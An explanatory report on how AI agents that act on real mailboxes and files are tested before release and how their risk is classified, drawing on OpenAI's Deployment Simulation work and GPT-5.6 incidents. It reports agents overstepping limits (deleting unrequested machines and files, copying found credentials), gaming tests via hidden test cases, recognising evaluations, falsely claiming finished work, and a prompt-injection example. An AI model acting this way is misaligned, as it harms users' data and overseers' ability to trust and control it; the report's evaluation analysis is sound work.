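# Pre-release testing of AI agents that act on user data: how risk is classified and governed

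## What does it mean to test an agent on real user data?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching a mailbox or deleting a file, and other software carries them out. Developers normally put an agent through a series of tests before offering it to the public. Early tests use invented data, but later ones, under names such as preview, pilot, beta or experiment, often use real people's mailboxes, files and accounts. An agent in these later tests can delete or disclose people's data just as a finished product can, so companies and regulators have to decide how far to treat the test like a release.

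### Agents, tool calls and permissions

Definitions of an agent differ more in wording than in substance. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 355 papers, describes an agent as a computational entity that uses a language model to select and carry out actions toward a goal. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) emphasizes tools, describing agents as systems that combine language models with ordinary software to call and execute external programs. EU law does not define the term, but the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* gives a working description of an agent as a system that takes in input from its environment and executes actions that may affect that environment. A chatbot that only writes answers does not fit any of these descriptions.

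The model acts through tool calls. A developer gives it a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the values it needs. A tool for deleting mail, for example, might need a message's identifier. To use a tool, the model outputs a structured request with the tool's name and those values. The surrounding software checks whether the agent has permission and, if so, runs the operation on the mail server and returns the result to the model, which then chooses its next step. One user instruction can lead to dozens of these calls. Because every call goes through this software, a developer can log a call without running it or hold it until a person approves.

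Permissions matter because an agent's mistakes can do very little harm or a great deal. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, runs an agent called Cowork that works in a user's files, browser and apps. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* separates read tools, which let the agent see content, from write tools, which let it change something. Reading doesn't alter a mailbox, but it exposes the contents to the agent and often to the developer's servers. Some write actions are easier to undo than others. A user can remove a wrong label in a second and can often recover a deleted message from the trash, but nobody can reliably recall a message once a stranger has read it. Developers have also started to let agents make payments. Giret (2026), in *Google Gemini Can Now Call Businesses and Complete Purchases on Users’ Behalf*, reported in November that Google's assistant could check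 out with Google Pay for users in the United States. Anthropic lists messages and purchases among the mistakes that are hard to undo, and Cowork asks before it permanently deletes a file in every approval mode.

Read and write permissions are also more dangerous together than apart. In a prompt injection, the agent reads text in a page, file or message and wrongly treats it as an instruction. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks for a summary of their email when one message contains an order to transfer $1,000. The attack needs an agent that can both read material from outsiders and take harmful actions, so removing either ability makes it much harder.

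An agent's settings screen is an unreliable guide to which of these powers it has. Michael and Roesner examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, although they had set that permission to "Needs approval". ChatGPT asked for approval in its ordinary chat mode, but its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, accessed Gmail freely and offered no permission settings for that browser. Both findings may be out of date because these products change quickly, but they still suggest that, to describe a test accurately, a developer should work from the calls that went through.

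### A mail assistant with 1,000 volunteers

In a hypothetical test, the developer of an unreleased mail assistant recruits 1,000 volunteers. Each volunteer connects a personal mailbox of 40,000 messages and gives the assistant 20 tasks a day for 14 days, for a total of 280,000 tasks. The assistant has access to 40 million messages, most of which no volunteer will ever ask about. It can search, read, label, draft, delete and send messages, but it has no payment tool.

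Suppose that on the third day a volunteer asks the assistant to clear out old newsletters and unsubscribe from them. The assistant searches too broadly and also finds a monthly circular from the volunteer's accountant and two years of the accountant's letters. It deletes these along with the newsletters, then writes to the accountant asking for no more mail.

How much harm this does depends on the stage at which it happens.

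### The stages between laboratory and general release

| Stage | Is the data real? | Are the effects real? | Who bears a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled test on invented data | No | No | The developer |
| Replay of past data | Yes, but old and copied | No | The developer, and the people in the data if the copy leaks |
| Shadow run | Yes, and current | No; the software records each proposed action and blocks it | The developer, and the people in the data if the logs leak |
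| Staff use | Yes | Yes | Employees, their employer and the people they deal with |
| Preview | Yes | Yes, within the tools that users grant | Users who chose to join, and the people they deal with |
| Canary release | Yes | Yes | A small share of users, perhaps unaware of it, and the people they deal with |
| General release | Yes | Yes | Any user, and the people they deal with |

In a controlled test on invented data, the accountant does not exist and the developer can reset the mailbox. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends building mock environments for such tests, with synthetic websites, documents and emails in which testers plant secrets and hostile instructions. It also recommends a sandbox, an isolated environment that imitates outside services, so that an agent can try to delete records or transfer money without affecting anything real.

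A replay is also a controlled test, but it runs on copies of real past cases. The accountant and the letters are now real, but the agent deletes only a copy and its message is never delivered. Replays are easy to repeat, and Qi and colleagues advise running them on a growing collection of past failures after every change to the agent.

In a shadow run, the agent reads the real messages in today's mailbox and proposes actions, which the software logs but does not carry out. Several works put great weight on this stage. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide to agents for small and medium-sized companies, calls it the most important discipline of all because it reveals missing data, false alarms and corrections that employees had been making unnoticed. Longer tasks are harder to test this way. If the software blocks a deletion at step three, the messages are still in the mailbox at step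 four, and the run may drift away from what would really have happened. Shadow runs also carry a risk to the people in the data, because the logs fill up with private correspondence. Qi and colleagues warn that testing can itself become a channel for leaks unless the developer redacts the logs and restricts access to them.

Staff use, previews and canary releases are all live tests, in which the agent acts on real accounts before general release, so the letters disappear and the accountant receives the message. These tests differ mainly in who takes part and whether they know. In staff use, the developer's own employees rely on the unreleased agent for their real work. Outside users join a preview by choice, as the 1,000 volunteers do. In a canary release, the developer switches a small share of users or requests to the new version and widens the share only if chosen measures stay within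 limits. Those users may notice nothing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook on systems that learn by trial and error, makes the same distinction between a passive shadow run, where the old controller still acts, and an active test that sends some users through the new one.

Developers sometimes change the order of these stages or return to an earlier one. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that help run computer services, starts with replay, then moves to shadow runs in which humans keep the authority to make changes, and then to canaries. It also recommends returning an agent to shadow mode if its unsupported actions increase. The right sequence also depends on the agent's tools. According to *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a canary that takes a share of the traffic may be enough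 for an agent that only summarises, but for one that changes records, it favours a shadow run or human approval of each action. It also cautions that restoring the previous version of an agent does not reverse what the newer version did outside the system, a limit that applies to every live test. For example, if the developer of the mail assistant withdrew it within the hour, the accountant would still have the message.

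The pipeline that Qi and colleagues set out goes straight from shadow mode to canary, leaving out staff use and previews. That is understandable in an engineering paper, but commercial and technical motives mix most in those two stages. A preview collects evidence and serves customers at the same time. According to PPC Land's *Anthropic opens Claude Code's automation power to everyone with Cowork*, Anthropic said it was releasing Cowork early, first to subscribers on its Max plan, to learn what people would use it for. Developers have good reason to want such evidence. Ge and colleagues found that controlled evaluations are common in research on agents, while evidence from sustained operation is much scarcer. But the burden of gathering it falls partly on users. Anthropic tells Cowork users, "You remain responsible for all actions taken by Claude", and lists messages, purchases and modified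 data among those actions.

### Release labels and actual exposure

Some frameworks try to define labels so that outsiders can tell from them what a feature can do. *CAGE-1* (2026), a scheme for evaluating agents in companies, reserves the term "experimental agent" for an agent that stays in a sandbox and has no sensitive data, no tools that change anything, and no access to production (the systems and data that real users depend on).

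Companies use "experimental" much more loosely. Anthropic's Cowork began as an experimental feature, labelled a "research preview". It could read, edit, rename, delete and create files in a folder the user had opened to it, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tests ‘Cowork,’ an AI Tool That Can Act on Files*. Anthropic's *Cowork, a research preview* suggested that users have it search their inbox and calendar for the details of a trip. Under the *CAGE-1* scheme, an agent with those powers could not count as experimental. Google's universal Gemini agent has wider access still. It works across Google Workspace, Slack and Microsoft 365 without constant input from the user. Sood (2026) reported in October, in *Google just gave Gemini a new role to fill at work*, that only business customers in a private preview could use it.

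Finished products can have narrower powers than these. On 24 November 2026, Google's *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* (2026) announced the general release of ready-made tools that connect outside agents to Gmail, Drive, Calendar and other services. Smith (2026), in *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers*, found that an agent using the Gmail tools could search, read threads, apply labels and create drafts. It could not send, reply or forward, as Google kept those tools for selected partners. A summariser with no write tools would have even narrower powers, and a developer could still give it a general release.

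An agent's powers can also change while its label stays the same. Three days after Google's announcement, *Google documents seven new Gmail MCP operations* (Kowalski, 2026) reported that the documentation now covered sending, replying and forwarding, along with four other mailbox tools. Labels can also differ for the same agent. Anthropic describes Cowork on web and mobile as a beta for Team plan customers but not for Pro and Max customers, so two people can use the same agent on the same kind of device while only one is formally testing it.

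The developer of the mail assistant may call its two-week test a research preview, a pilot or a limited beta, but the assistant has the same delete and send tools under each name. Ranking risk by release label will therefore get some cases backwards, such as rating a preview that deletes files as less risky than a released tool that can only draft.

### People who never volunteered

Only the 1,000 volunteers can read a description of the test and decide whether to join, but other people wrote many of those 40 million messages. If each volunteer corresponds with only 50 people, the test reaches as many as 50,000 outsiders. Colleagues appear in attached files and shared calendars. Family members, including some children, appear in letters from schools and doctors. The assistant can expose what these people wrote once it has permission to read, and it can also affect them directly if it has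 permission to send.

An incident in September 2026 shows how the second kind of exposure can look to an outsider. It involved Muse, a personal agent from Meta that was already on general release, so it was not a test. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), retelling a report in the Guardian, describes a buyer in Toronto who asked about a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace, agreed a price and received the seller's home address. When he wrote that he had arrived, he got the answer "yep I'm here!", but nobody came out. Muse had written all the seller's messages, and the seller did not know that anyone had agreed to buy the keyboard or had his address. Sataua's *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* (2026) treats the case as a question of how much access such agents should have.

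The seller had entered his address as the pickup location but said he never allowed Muse to give it to buyers. When Sood (2026) wrote *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, it was still unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or acted on authorization it already had. Either way, the buyer had never signed up for Muse and believed throughout that he was writing to the seller. If Muse had been in preview, he would have had no way of knowing that.

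The accountant in the invented example and everyone else who writes to a volunteer during those 14 days are in the same position. Before the first volunteer connects a mailbox, the developer needs to know how risky the test is, who must approve it, and whether it already legally counts as deployment.

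## How well do controlled tests predict what an agent will do in live use?

Controlled tests can predict an agent's common failures fairly well if developers build the tests from records of real use. Such tests are much worse at predicting rare failures and what happens after an agent changes something outside the test. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI, which in 2026 published forecasts of how often its models would misbehave after release and checked those forecasts against real traffic.

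### What a clean test can show

Suppose the developer of the mail assistant runs 3,000 tasks on invented mailboxes, and the assistant never deletes a message it should have kept. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If the assistant fails each task with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of 3,000 clean runs is (1 − *p*)^3,000. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

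(1 − *p*)^3,000 = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 / 3,000 = 0.1%

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because after *n* clean runs the bound is close to 3/*n*. The live test has 280,000 tasks, so a perfect score in the controlled test is compatible with wrongful deletions in 0.1% of them, or about 280 in two weeks (20 a day). The developer would need about 840,000 clean runs to lower the bound to one expected deletion.

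The real number may be far lower than 280. It may also be higher, because the calculation assumes that the grader catches every failure, that the runs are independent, and that test tasks are like live ones. If the grader misses half the failures, the bound doubles to 560. Runs that share a mailbox are not independent. Suppose the assistant fails only in mailboxes with an unusual folder structure, which one person in 50 has. If the developer spreads the 3,000 tasks over ten mailboxes, there is an 82% chance that none of them has the structure, even if the ten are as varied as real ones. Running more tasks on the same ten would not change that chance. About 20 of the 1,000 volunteers would have the structure.

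### Why live tasks differ from test tasks

The weakest of these assumptions is usually that test tasks resemble live ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) points out that developers tend to write test prompts by hand, generate them, or pick them because they are likely to cause failures. Such prompts are good for finding faults, but the failure rate on them is not the rate users will encounter. They can also leave out uses that nobody on the team thought of.

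Test data is also tidier than real data. An invented mailbox contains only what its creator put there, and whoever writes a newsletter task may not think to add an accountant whose monthly circular looks like a newsletter. A mock mail server usually responds promptly and correctly, while real services time out or return errors, and Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave. Nobody in an invented mailbox writes back, but in live use the accountant might reply to ask what was wrong, and the assistant would have to handle a message that no test contained.

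Short tests also miss risks that build up over long runs. A coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one task. If each call had a 0.1% chance of a harmful mistake, a test task of five calls would go wrong 0.5% of the time, but a live task of 200 calls would go wrong about 18% of the time.

Some models find ways to pass a test without doing the work. METR, an independent evaluator, estimates how long a task a model can complete on its own. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, METR could not settle on an estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model so often used shortcuts, such as finding hidden test cases. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted the shortcuts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. A score that depends so heavily on the scoring rule is a poor guide to what the model would do in a mailbox, which has no hidden test cases to find.

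A model may also recognise that it is in a test and behave better than it otherwise would.

### How Deployment Simulation works

In June 2026 OpenAI published Deployment Simulation, a method that removes several of these differences at once. It replays real past conversations on a large scale, with a new model in place of the old one. Williams and colleagues describe five steps.

1. The developers draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and remove the old reply and everything after it.
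2. The candidate model, which is not yet public, writes a new reply in an environment that resembles production.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. The developers fix the grading instructions, and another model grades each new reply. The share of replies with a given fault is the forecast for that fault.
5. After release, the developers run the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compare the two rates.

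With random sampling, ordinary requests dominate the test, as they do live use. The last step is just as important because it lets the developers find out when a forecast was wrong. They can't do this with a score on an ordinary test, which includes no checkable prediction about live use.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. All came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and OpenAI automatically removed names and other identifying details before the analysis. It left out business accounts, its own employees, conversations with attached files, and all traffic from Codex, its coding agent. The main results therefore describe a chatbot with some tools, such as a web browser, and are only indirect evidence about an agent that can delete files or send messages.

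### How accurate the forecasts were

The strictest check used GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. The team registered forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the outcomes, then graded about 700,000 conversations from the model's second and third weeks of use. The results were uneven.

| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
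|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Claiming to have finished work it had not done | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for tool results was very accurate and showed before release that a serious fault would triple. The last forecast got the direction of change wrong and was too low by a factor of 21.

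The typical error across all the forecasts was much smaller than that. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's summary of the work, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000.

It is easier to predict whether a fault will become more or less common in a new model than by how much, and knowing the direction may be enough for some release decisions. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing tests, which use difficult prompts from past traffic. In 13 cases, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%). With smaller changes included,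 the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases (74%) and the difficult prompts in 16 (59%). The simulation also covered faults for which OpenAI had no set of difficult prompts, such as lying about tools. With these included, it correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the large changes.

However, a forecast that required far less work did about as well on size. It assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but it was no better on average. Among the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer in 8. Developers most need to know about these larger changes, but before release nobody knows which categories will have them.

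The timing of the forecasts also weakens the evidence a little. OpenAI registered a first set on 6 March, before the release, then improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The second set was blind to the results but was not produced entirely before release. The March forecasts did not beat either rival method by a statistically significant margin. The April forecasts did beat the difficult prompts, but after seeing the outcomes, the team corrected an error that had made those prompts look less accurate than they were. The simulation's remaining lead was only just statistically significant, and Williams and colleagues do not treat the corrected result as confirmed.

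To find the source of the errors, the researchers also simulated GPT-5.4 on its own past conversations. Neither the model nor the requests had changed, so any remaining gap had to come from the simulation itself. The simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between the replay and production software, which they have since fixed. This is encouraging for chat, but an agent depends on its environment far more than a chatbot does, so the same kind of error could be larger and harder to fix.

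OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure at exactly that rate would still happen once or twice in the mail assistant's 280,000 tasks. The limit is higher for faults that nobody has thought to track, because the audit has to find several examples. Williams and colleagues assumed that the audit would reliably detect a new fault that appeared at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. On that assumption, they could rule out new faults only down to a rate of about 1 in 35,000, which would produce eight failures in the live mail test.

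There is some evidence that the audit works above that level. The browser-as-calculator fault, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking, first appeared in GPT-5.1. The researchers later ran the audit on a simulation of that release, and it found the fault. But this was a single, fairly common behaviour that they already knew about. For rare and severe failures, OpenAI still relies on tests designed to provoke them.

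### Whether the model can recognise the test

Deployment Simulation did best on test recognition, meaning whether a model can tell that it is being tested. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own earlier conversations and asked whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations. For six groups of traditional tests, including coding tasks and mathematics problems, the figure ranged from 98.9% to 100%. The model seems to have recognised most of these by obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file named "solution.py".

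A model that can identify a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested while it works. The researchers therefore also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. They found such statements in 26.8% of runs in one set of tests for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its instructions. The rate was 0.018% in real conversations and 0.007% in simulated ones, and the researchers found none in the coding and mathematics tests. The statements were therefore most common in the tests designed to reveal bad behaviour. A monitor also judged that awareness of the test influenced the model's decisions more often in the scheming tests than in simulated conversations.

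The developer of the mail assistant could reduce this problem by using copies of real mailboxes, with their owners' permission, instead of invented ones. A mailbox with five senders and a password planted in the second message probably looks like a test. The recognition figures come from chat, where the candidate model produces only one reply. An agent also sees the results of its tool calls, and each unrealistic result is another clue that it is being tested.

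### Simulated tools for coding agents

When a developer replays a coding agent's past run with a new model, the new model may read different files, run different programs or send a server different queries. The old record has no results for those commands. Connecting the new model to the live systems would supply the results, but it could also cause the leaks and damage that the test is meant to forecast.

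Williams and colleagues had a second language model stand in for the tools. When the candidate issues a command, the simulator produces a plausible result. They tried this on about 120,000 Codex runs by OpenAI employees, choosing only runs for which they had the complete state of the code. They also gave the simulator four kinds of help:

- the record of the original run, so that an identical command could get an identical result
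- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container where the simulator could actually execute many commands
- a database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

A judge model then saw two endings of the same run, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulation ran without the extra help, and 49.5% of the time when it ran with all four kinds. Guessing would give 50%. The researchers also simulated GPT-5.4 on staff tasks and found rates of misbehaviour similar to those in real staff traffic.

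This is a large improvement, but the judge measured only whether an ending looked real. A simulator could report that a deletion had succeeded when the real server would have refused it, and the judge might still find the ending plausible. The judge and the simulator were both based on GPT-5.4, so they may also miss the same errors. The original record is least useful when the new model takes a very different path from the old one. If the new model deletes something that the old model never touched, the simulator has to predict the result of a risky action without its best source of information.

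### A replication with public conversations

Outsiders cannot repeat these forecasts because only OpenAI has access to its traffic. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested a public substitute, WildChat, which contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its participants received free access to older ChatGPT models and agreed to the publication of their anonymised chats. Sheahan and Carroll had newer models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in OpenAI's real traffic.

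The results were good considering the age of the data. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues report that predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent data. Tests with WildChat also identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model's private reasoning helps a grader judge whether a false statement was deliberate, but outsiders usually cannot see it. Hiding the reasoning raised the average error for such faults from 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

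The results were much worse for agents. Sheahan and Carroll identified six faults that seemed most connected to agentic work, including false claims of finished work and lies about tools, and errors for these were about 37 times larger than for the others. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations they used had at most two user messages, and few resemble a long task with tools. Data like this would give an outside auditor little help in forecasting the mail assistant's behaviour.

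### What replay cannot show about side effects

A replay can show what an agent tries to do. If the developer replayed the volunteer's request to clear out old newsletters, the grader would see the assistant select the accountant's letters and call the delete tool. By replaying thousands of such requests, the developer could estimate how often the assistant attempts a wrongful deletion.

The replay cannot show the effects of the attempt, such as whether the volunteer would have noticed in time to recover the letters from the trash, or how the accountant would have responded to a request to stop sending mail. A simulator could generate the accountant's answer, but the developer would have nothing to compare it with, because nobody sent the accountant that request.

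Like a shadow run, a replay misses the later effects of a mistake, because the letters are still in the mailbox. In live use, a volunteer might ask the following week for a tax reference number that was in one of the missing letters. The assistant might report that there is no such number, or take a wrong one from another message. OpenAI's method regenerates a single response, and Williams and colleagues say that simulating further turns did not noticeably improve their estimates in preliminary experiments. That may be true of chat but not of an agent whose earlier actions change the data it works on.

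Users who trust a more capable agent may also give it bigger jobs and check its work less, and records of an older product contain few such cases. Williams and colleagues caution that their results don't show how well the method works after sudden jumps in a model's abilities. The mail assistant would be an extreme case. If nobody has used an earlier version, the developer has no past runs to replay and has to borrow requests from another product.

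### What OpenAI's tests showed about GPT-5.6

OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models in July 2026, after a preview for users whom the White House had approved. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a report on the models' risks and safeguards, includes tests of destructive behaviour that can be roughly compared with what happened after the release.

One controlled test measured whether a model could finish a coding task without overwriting the user's changes and data, which the testers had deliberately put in its way. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, scored 0.83, against 0.88 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI described the new score as strong and slightly below the old one. If the score is the share of tasks in which the model destroyed nothing, failures rose by about 40%, from 12 to 17 in every 100. The tasks were hard by design, so neither score predicts the failure rate in ordinary use. The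 drop is still a warning, particularly because OpenAI had previously given its models extra cautionary instructions and now relied on training instead.

OpenAI also ran Deployment Simulation on two kinds of traffic and got opposite results. In simulated ChatGPT conversations, Sol concealed uncertainty less often than GPT-5.5 and made about 30% fewer false claims that work was finished. In simulated coding work by OpenAI's staff, Sol misbehaved more often than GPT-5.5. A developer who replayed only the chats would have concluded that Sol was mostly an improvement.

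For the coding simulation, OpenAI had both models continue the same past tasks. Sol more often took actions at severity level 3, meaning actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The simulated tools were somewhat less convincing than in the earlier study, and a judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 42% of the time. But OpenAI's employees were already using Sol in their real work, and monitoring of that work showed increases of similar size, so the simulation correctly predicted the direction and rough size of the change for staff use.

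OpenAI called the absolute rates low. The blogger thezvi disagreed in *GPT-5.6*. He read the preview card's chart as showing that Sol circumvented restrictions at this severity in about 0.25% of coding tasks, and argued that this was a minimum because users don't always find out what an agent did. Mail tasks are different from coding tasks, but the same rate over 280,000 tasks would mean about 700 incidents.

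In one such incident during staff use, according to OpenAI, an employee authorised Sol to delete three remote virtual machines, which are computers simulated on a company's servers. Sol could not find them where it looked, so it chose three other machines without asking, stopped programs running on them and removed working copies of code. It stopped after the employee objected, and later acknowledged that unsaved work on one machine might be lost. This was a live test with a real loss, although the person affected worked for the developer.

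OpenAI attributed such behaviour to overeagerness and a tendency to treat anything as permitted unless the user had clearly forbidden it. It advised users to supervise the model on long coding tasks. It also cautioned that the staff results did not directly measure safety for outside users, whose work and computers differ from its employees'.

### The deletions after release

Within days of the release, users began to report lost files. The AI Incident Database's *OpenAI Codex* describes a case from 10 July, when the investor Matt Shumer reported that Sol had deleted most of the files in his Mac's home directory during a cleanup. A second agent, which Sol had started to help with the task, reportedly got the path to a directory wrong and ran a command that deletes everything in it. Shumer stopped the process partway through. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete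 Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* reports that the software engineer Bruno Lemos wrote a few days later that Sol had deleted his entire production database. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) describes the case of another developer, Joey Kudish, who had backups. He said that the model finished his task correctly and then began a cleanup he had never requested.

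These are the users' own accounts, but OpenAI confirmed part of them. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI as saying that the company had investigated "a handful of reports" of unexpected deletions. Most commonly, the user had given Codex full access to the computer and turned off its protections, including the sandbox that limits what it can reach. The model then tried to point $HOME, the setting that normally holds the location of the user's home directory, to a temporary folder, and deleted the home directory by mistake. That explanation fits Shumer's account well but does not obviously account for a deleted production database, which Sottiaux's statement did not mention.

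The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reported that OpenAI considered such deletions extremely rare but said they should not happen even with the protections off. The company planned additional safeguards and clearer guidance towards safer permission settings. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update to the system card, states that Codex was still running the July version of Sol on 6 August, so any fix in the first month had to come from those measures rather than a new model.

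OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) says that the incidents affected users globally, but it does not independently confirm any case. An AI system wrote the summary from press coverage, and the OECD does not present it as an official view.

The tests showed before release that Sol was more likely than its predecessor to take destructive actions nobody had asked for, but they were less informative about this particular accident. OpenAI's monitor identifies misbehaviour largely from a model's written reasoning, and a model that confuses two directories may show no sign of bad intent there. The simulation also ran commands in a container with a copy of the code, where deleting the home directory destroys little of value compared with the years of work that can be lost on a personal computer.

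Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the forecast was right about frequency, because the company has not said how many deletions occurred or in how many tasks. Users' reports cannot establish a rate either, and they do not show that Sol deleted files more often than earlier models. *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* (2026), a GPT-5.4 user's report from March, describes a similar loss of files across several folders. A popular new model also attracts more users and more attention, and either could increase complaints even if the failure rate stayed the same. OpenAI's simulation is better evidence for comparing the models because it gave both the same tasks, although those tasks came from OpenAI's own staff.

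## How is the risk of an experimental agent feature classified?

A risk assessment has to estimate both how often an agent will fail and how much harm each failure could do. Developers and lawyers both call the result a "risk level", but they apply the phrase to different things. Engineers may rank a single action, such as sending an email. A review team may rank a whole feature, such as inbox clean-up, in which the agent chooses among many actions. Under the EU AI Act, a system's class depends on the use its provider intends. These rankings often differ, so a feature that can do serious damage may have no special status in law.

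### The class of an action

An action's risk class depends mainly on whether anyone can undo it, whether it reaches outsiders, how sensitive the data is, and how much a single request can change. All four factors appear in some form in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that use agents. IMDA adds the setting's tolerance for error, which is lower for payments than for summaries of internal meetings. It lists the factors that make a mistake more likely, such as a complex task, separately from those that make it more severe, which is useful because a rare mistake can still be severe.

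Reversibility is the hardest of these to judge. An engineer may call an action reversible because the software can restore the old record, even though the action may already have affected people, as when someone reads an email before the sender recalls it. IMDA makes a similar point about contracts and sales, which create obligations that remain after the data is corrected. Its example of an easily reversed action is scheduling a meeting, which the agent can reschedule, but this works only if someone notices the mistake in time. IMDA also warns that an agent's mistakes with medical appointments could affect a patient's health. Moving the appointment afterwards would not undo that effect.

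The mail assistant's four main functions could be classified as follows.

| Function | Can anyone undo it? | Does it reach outsiders? | How much can one request change? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise | The volunteer can check the original, but may already have relied on the summary | No | Nothing in the mailbox | Low |
| Label | Yes, unless the volunteer has already missed something important | No | Up to 40,000 messages | Low, or medium in bulk |
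| Delete | Yes, while the message is in the trash and if the volunteer notices | Only indirectly | Up to 40,000 messages | Medium, or high if permanent or in bulk |
| Send | No | Yes | As many people as the assistant writes to | High |

These classes are judgements, and another developer could reasonably draw the lines elsewhere. The table leaves out sensitivity because all four functions work on the same mailbox, with the same bank statements and medical letters. Sensitivity matters most for sending, which can disclose those letters to a stranger. Scoring each factor and taking the average would be a mistake. A typical email changes nothing in the mailbox and goes to one person, so an average could rank sending below bulk labelling, even though only sending can release private information that can't be taken back.

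### Severity scales for misbehaviour

OpenAI ranks misbehaviour after it has happened, on a severity scale from 0 to 4. Level 3 includes disabling monitoring systems, uploading possibly sensitive data to unapproved services and making unrequested deletions. GPT-5.6 Sol showed more misbehaviour at this level than its predecessor. Level 4 applies only when the monitor flags an action as part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI has never observed Sol at level 4, and only artificial tests of the monitor have triggered it.

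The upper levels therefore depend on what the user would have accepted and what the model was trying to achieve, and only partly on the damage. If a volunteer asks the mail assistant to delete 500 newsletters and it does, it has not misbehaved. The same tool call on the accountant's letters could reach level 3. A level 4 action differs from a level 3 action in the model's plan, and does not necessarily destroy more.

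A scale based on damage alone would miss some important cases, such as one incident during use by OpenAI's staff. Sol was running a job that could not read its cloud files. It searched hidden stores of credentials on the user's computer, copied access tokens to another machine and restarted the job. The user had asked it to keep the work running but had not authorised it to find and move credentials. OpenAI reports no loss, but an agent that uses whatever credentials it finds can go far beyond the access its developer planned for.

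A developer needs action classes to help decide before a test which tool calls require approval, and severity levels to help decide during the test which incidents are serious enough to stop it. Severity counts are comparable over time only if the definitions stay the same. OpenAI cautions that the levels in its July report are similar to those in earlier reports but not directly comparable.

### From actions to features

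The same action can be more dangerous in one feature than in another. When a volunteer selects a message and tells the assistant to delete it, the volunteer has already decided what to delete. If the volunteer instead asks the assistant to clear out old newsletters, the assistant decides what counts as a newsletter and how far back to search. A developer classifying a feature therefore has to consider the agent's autonomy, the breadth of its access and its exposure to untrusted text, as well as the class of each action.

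IMDA distinguishes what an agent's tools and permissions allow it to do from its autonomy, meaning how far it decides its own steps. It describes four degrees of human involvement: a person approves every action, approves significant steps, approves only critical steps and failures, or only observes. If the mail assistant moved from the first degree to the last, it would have the same tools, but no one would have a chance to stop a mistake before it happened.

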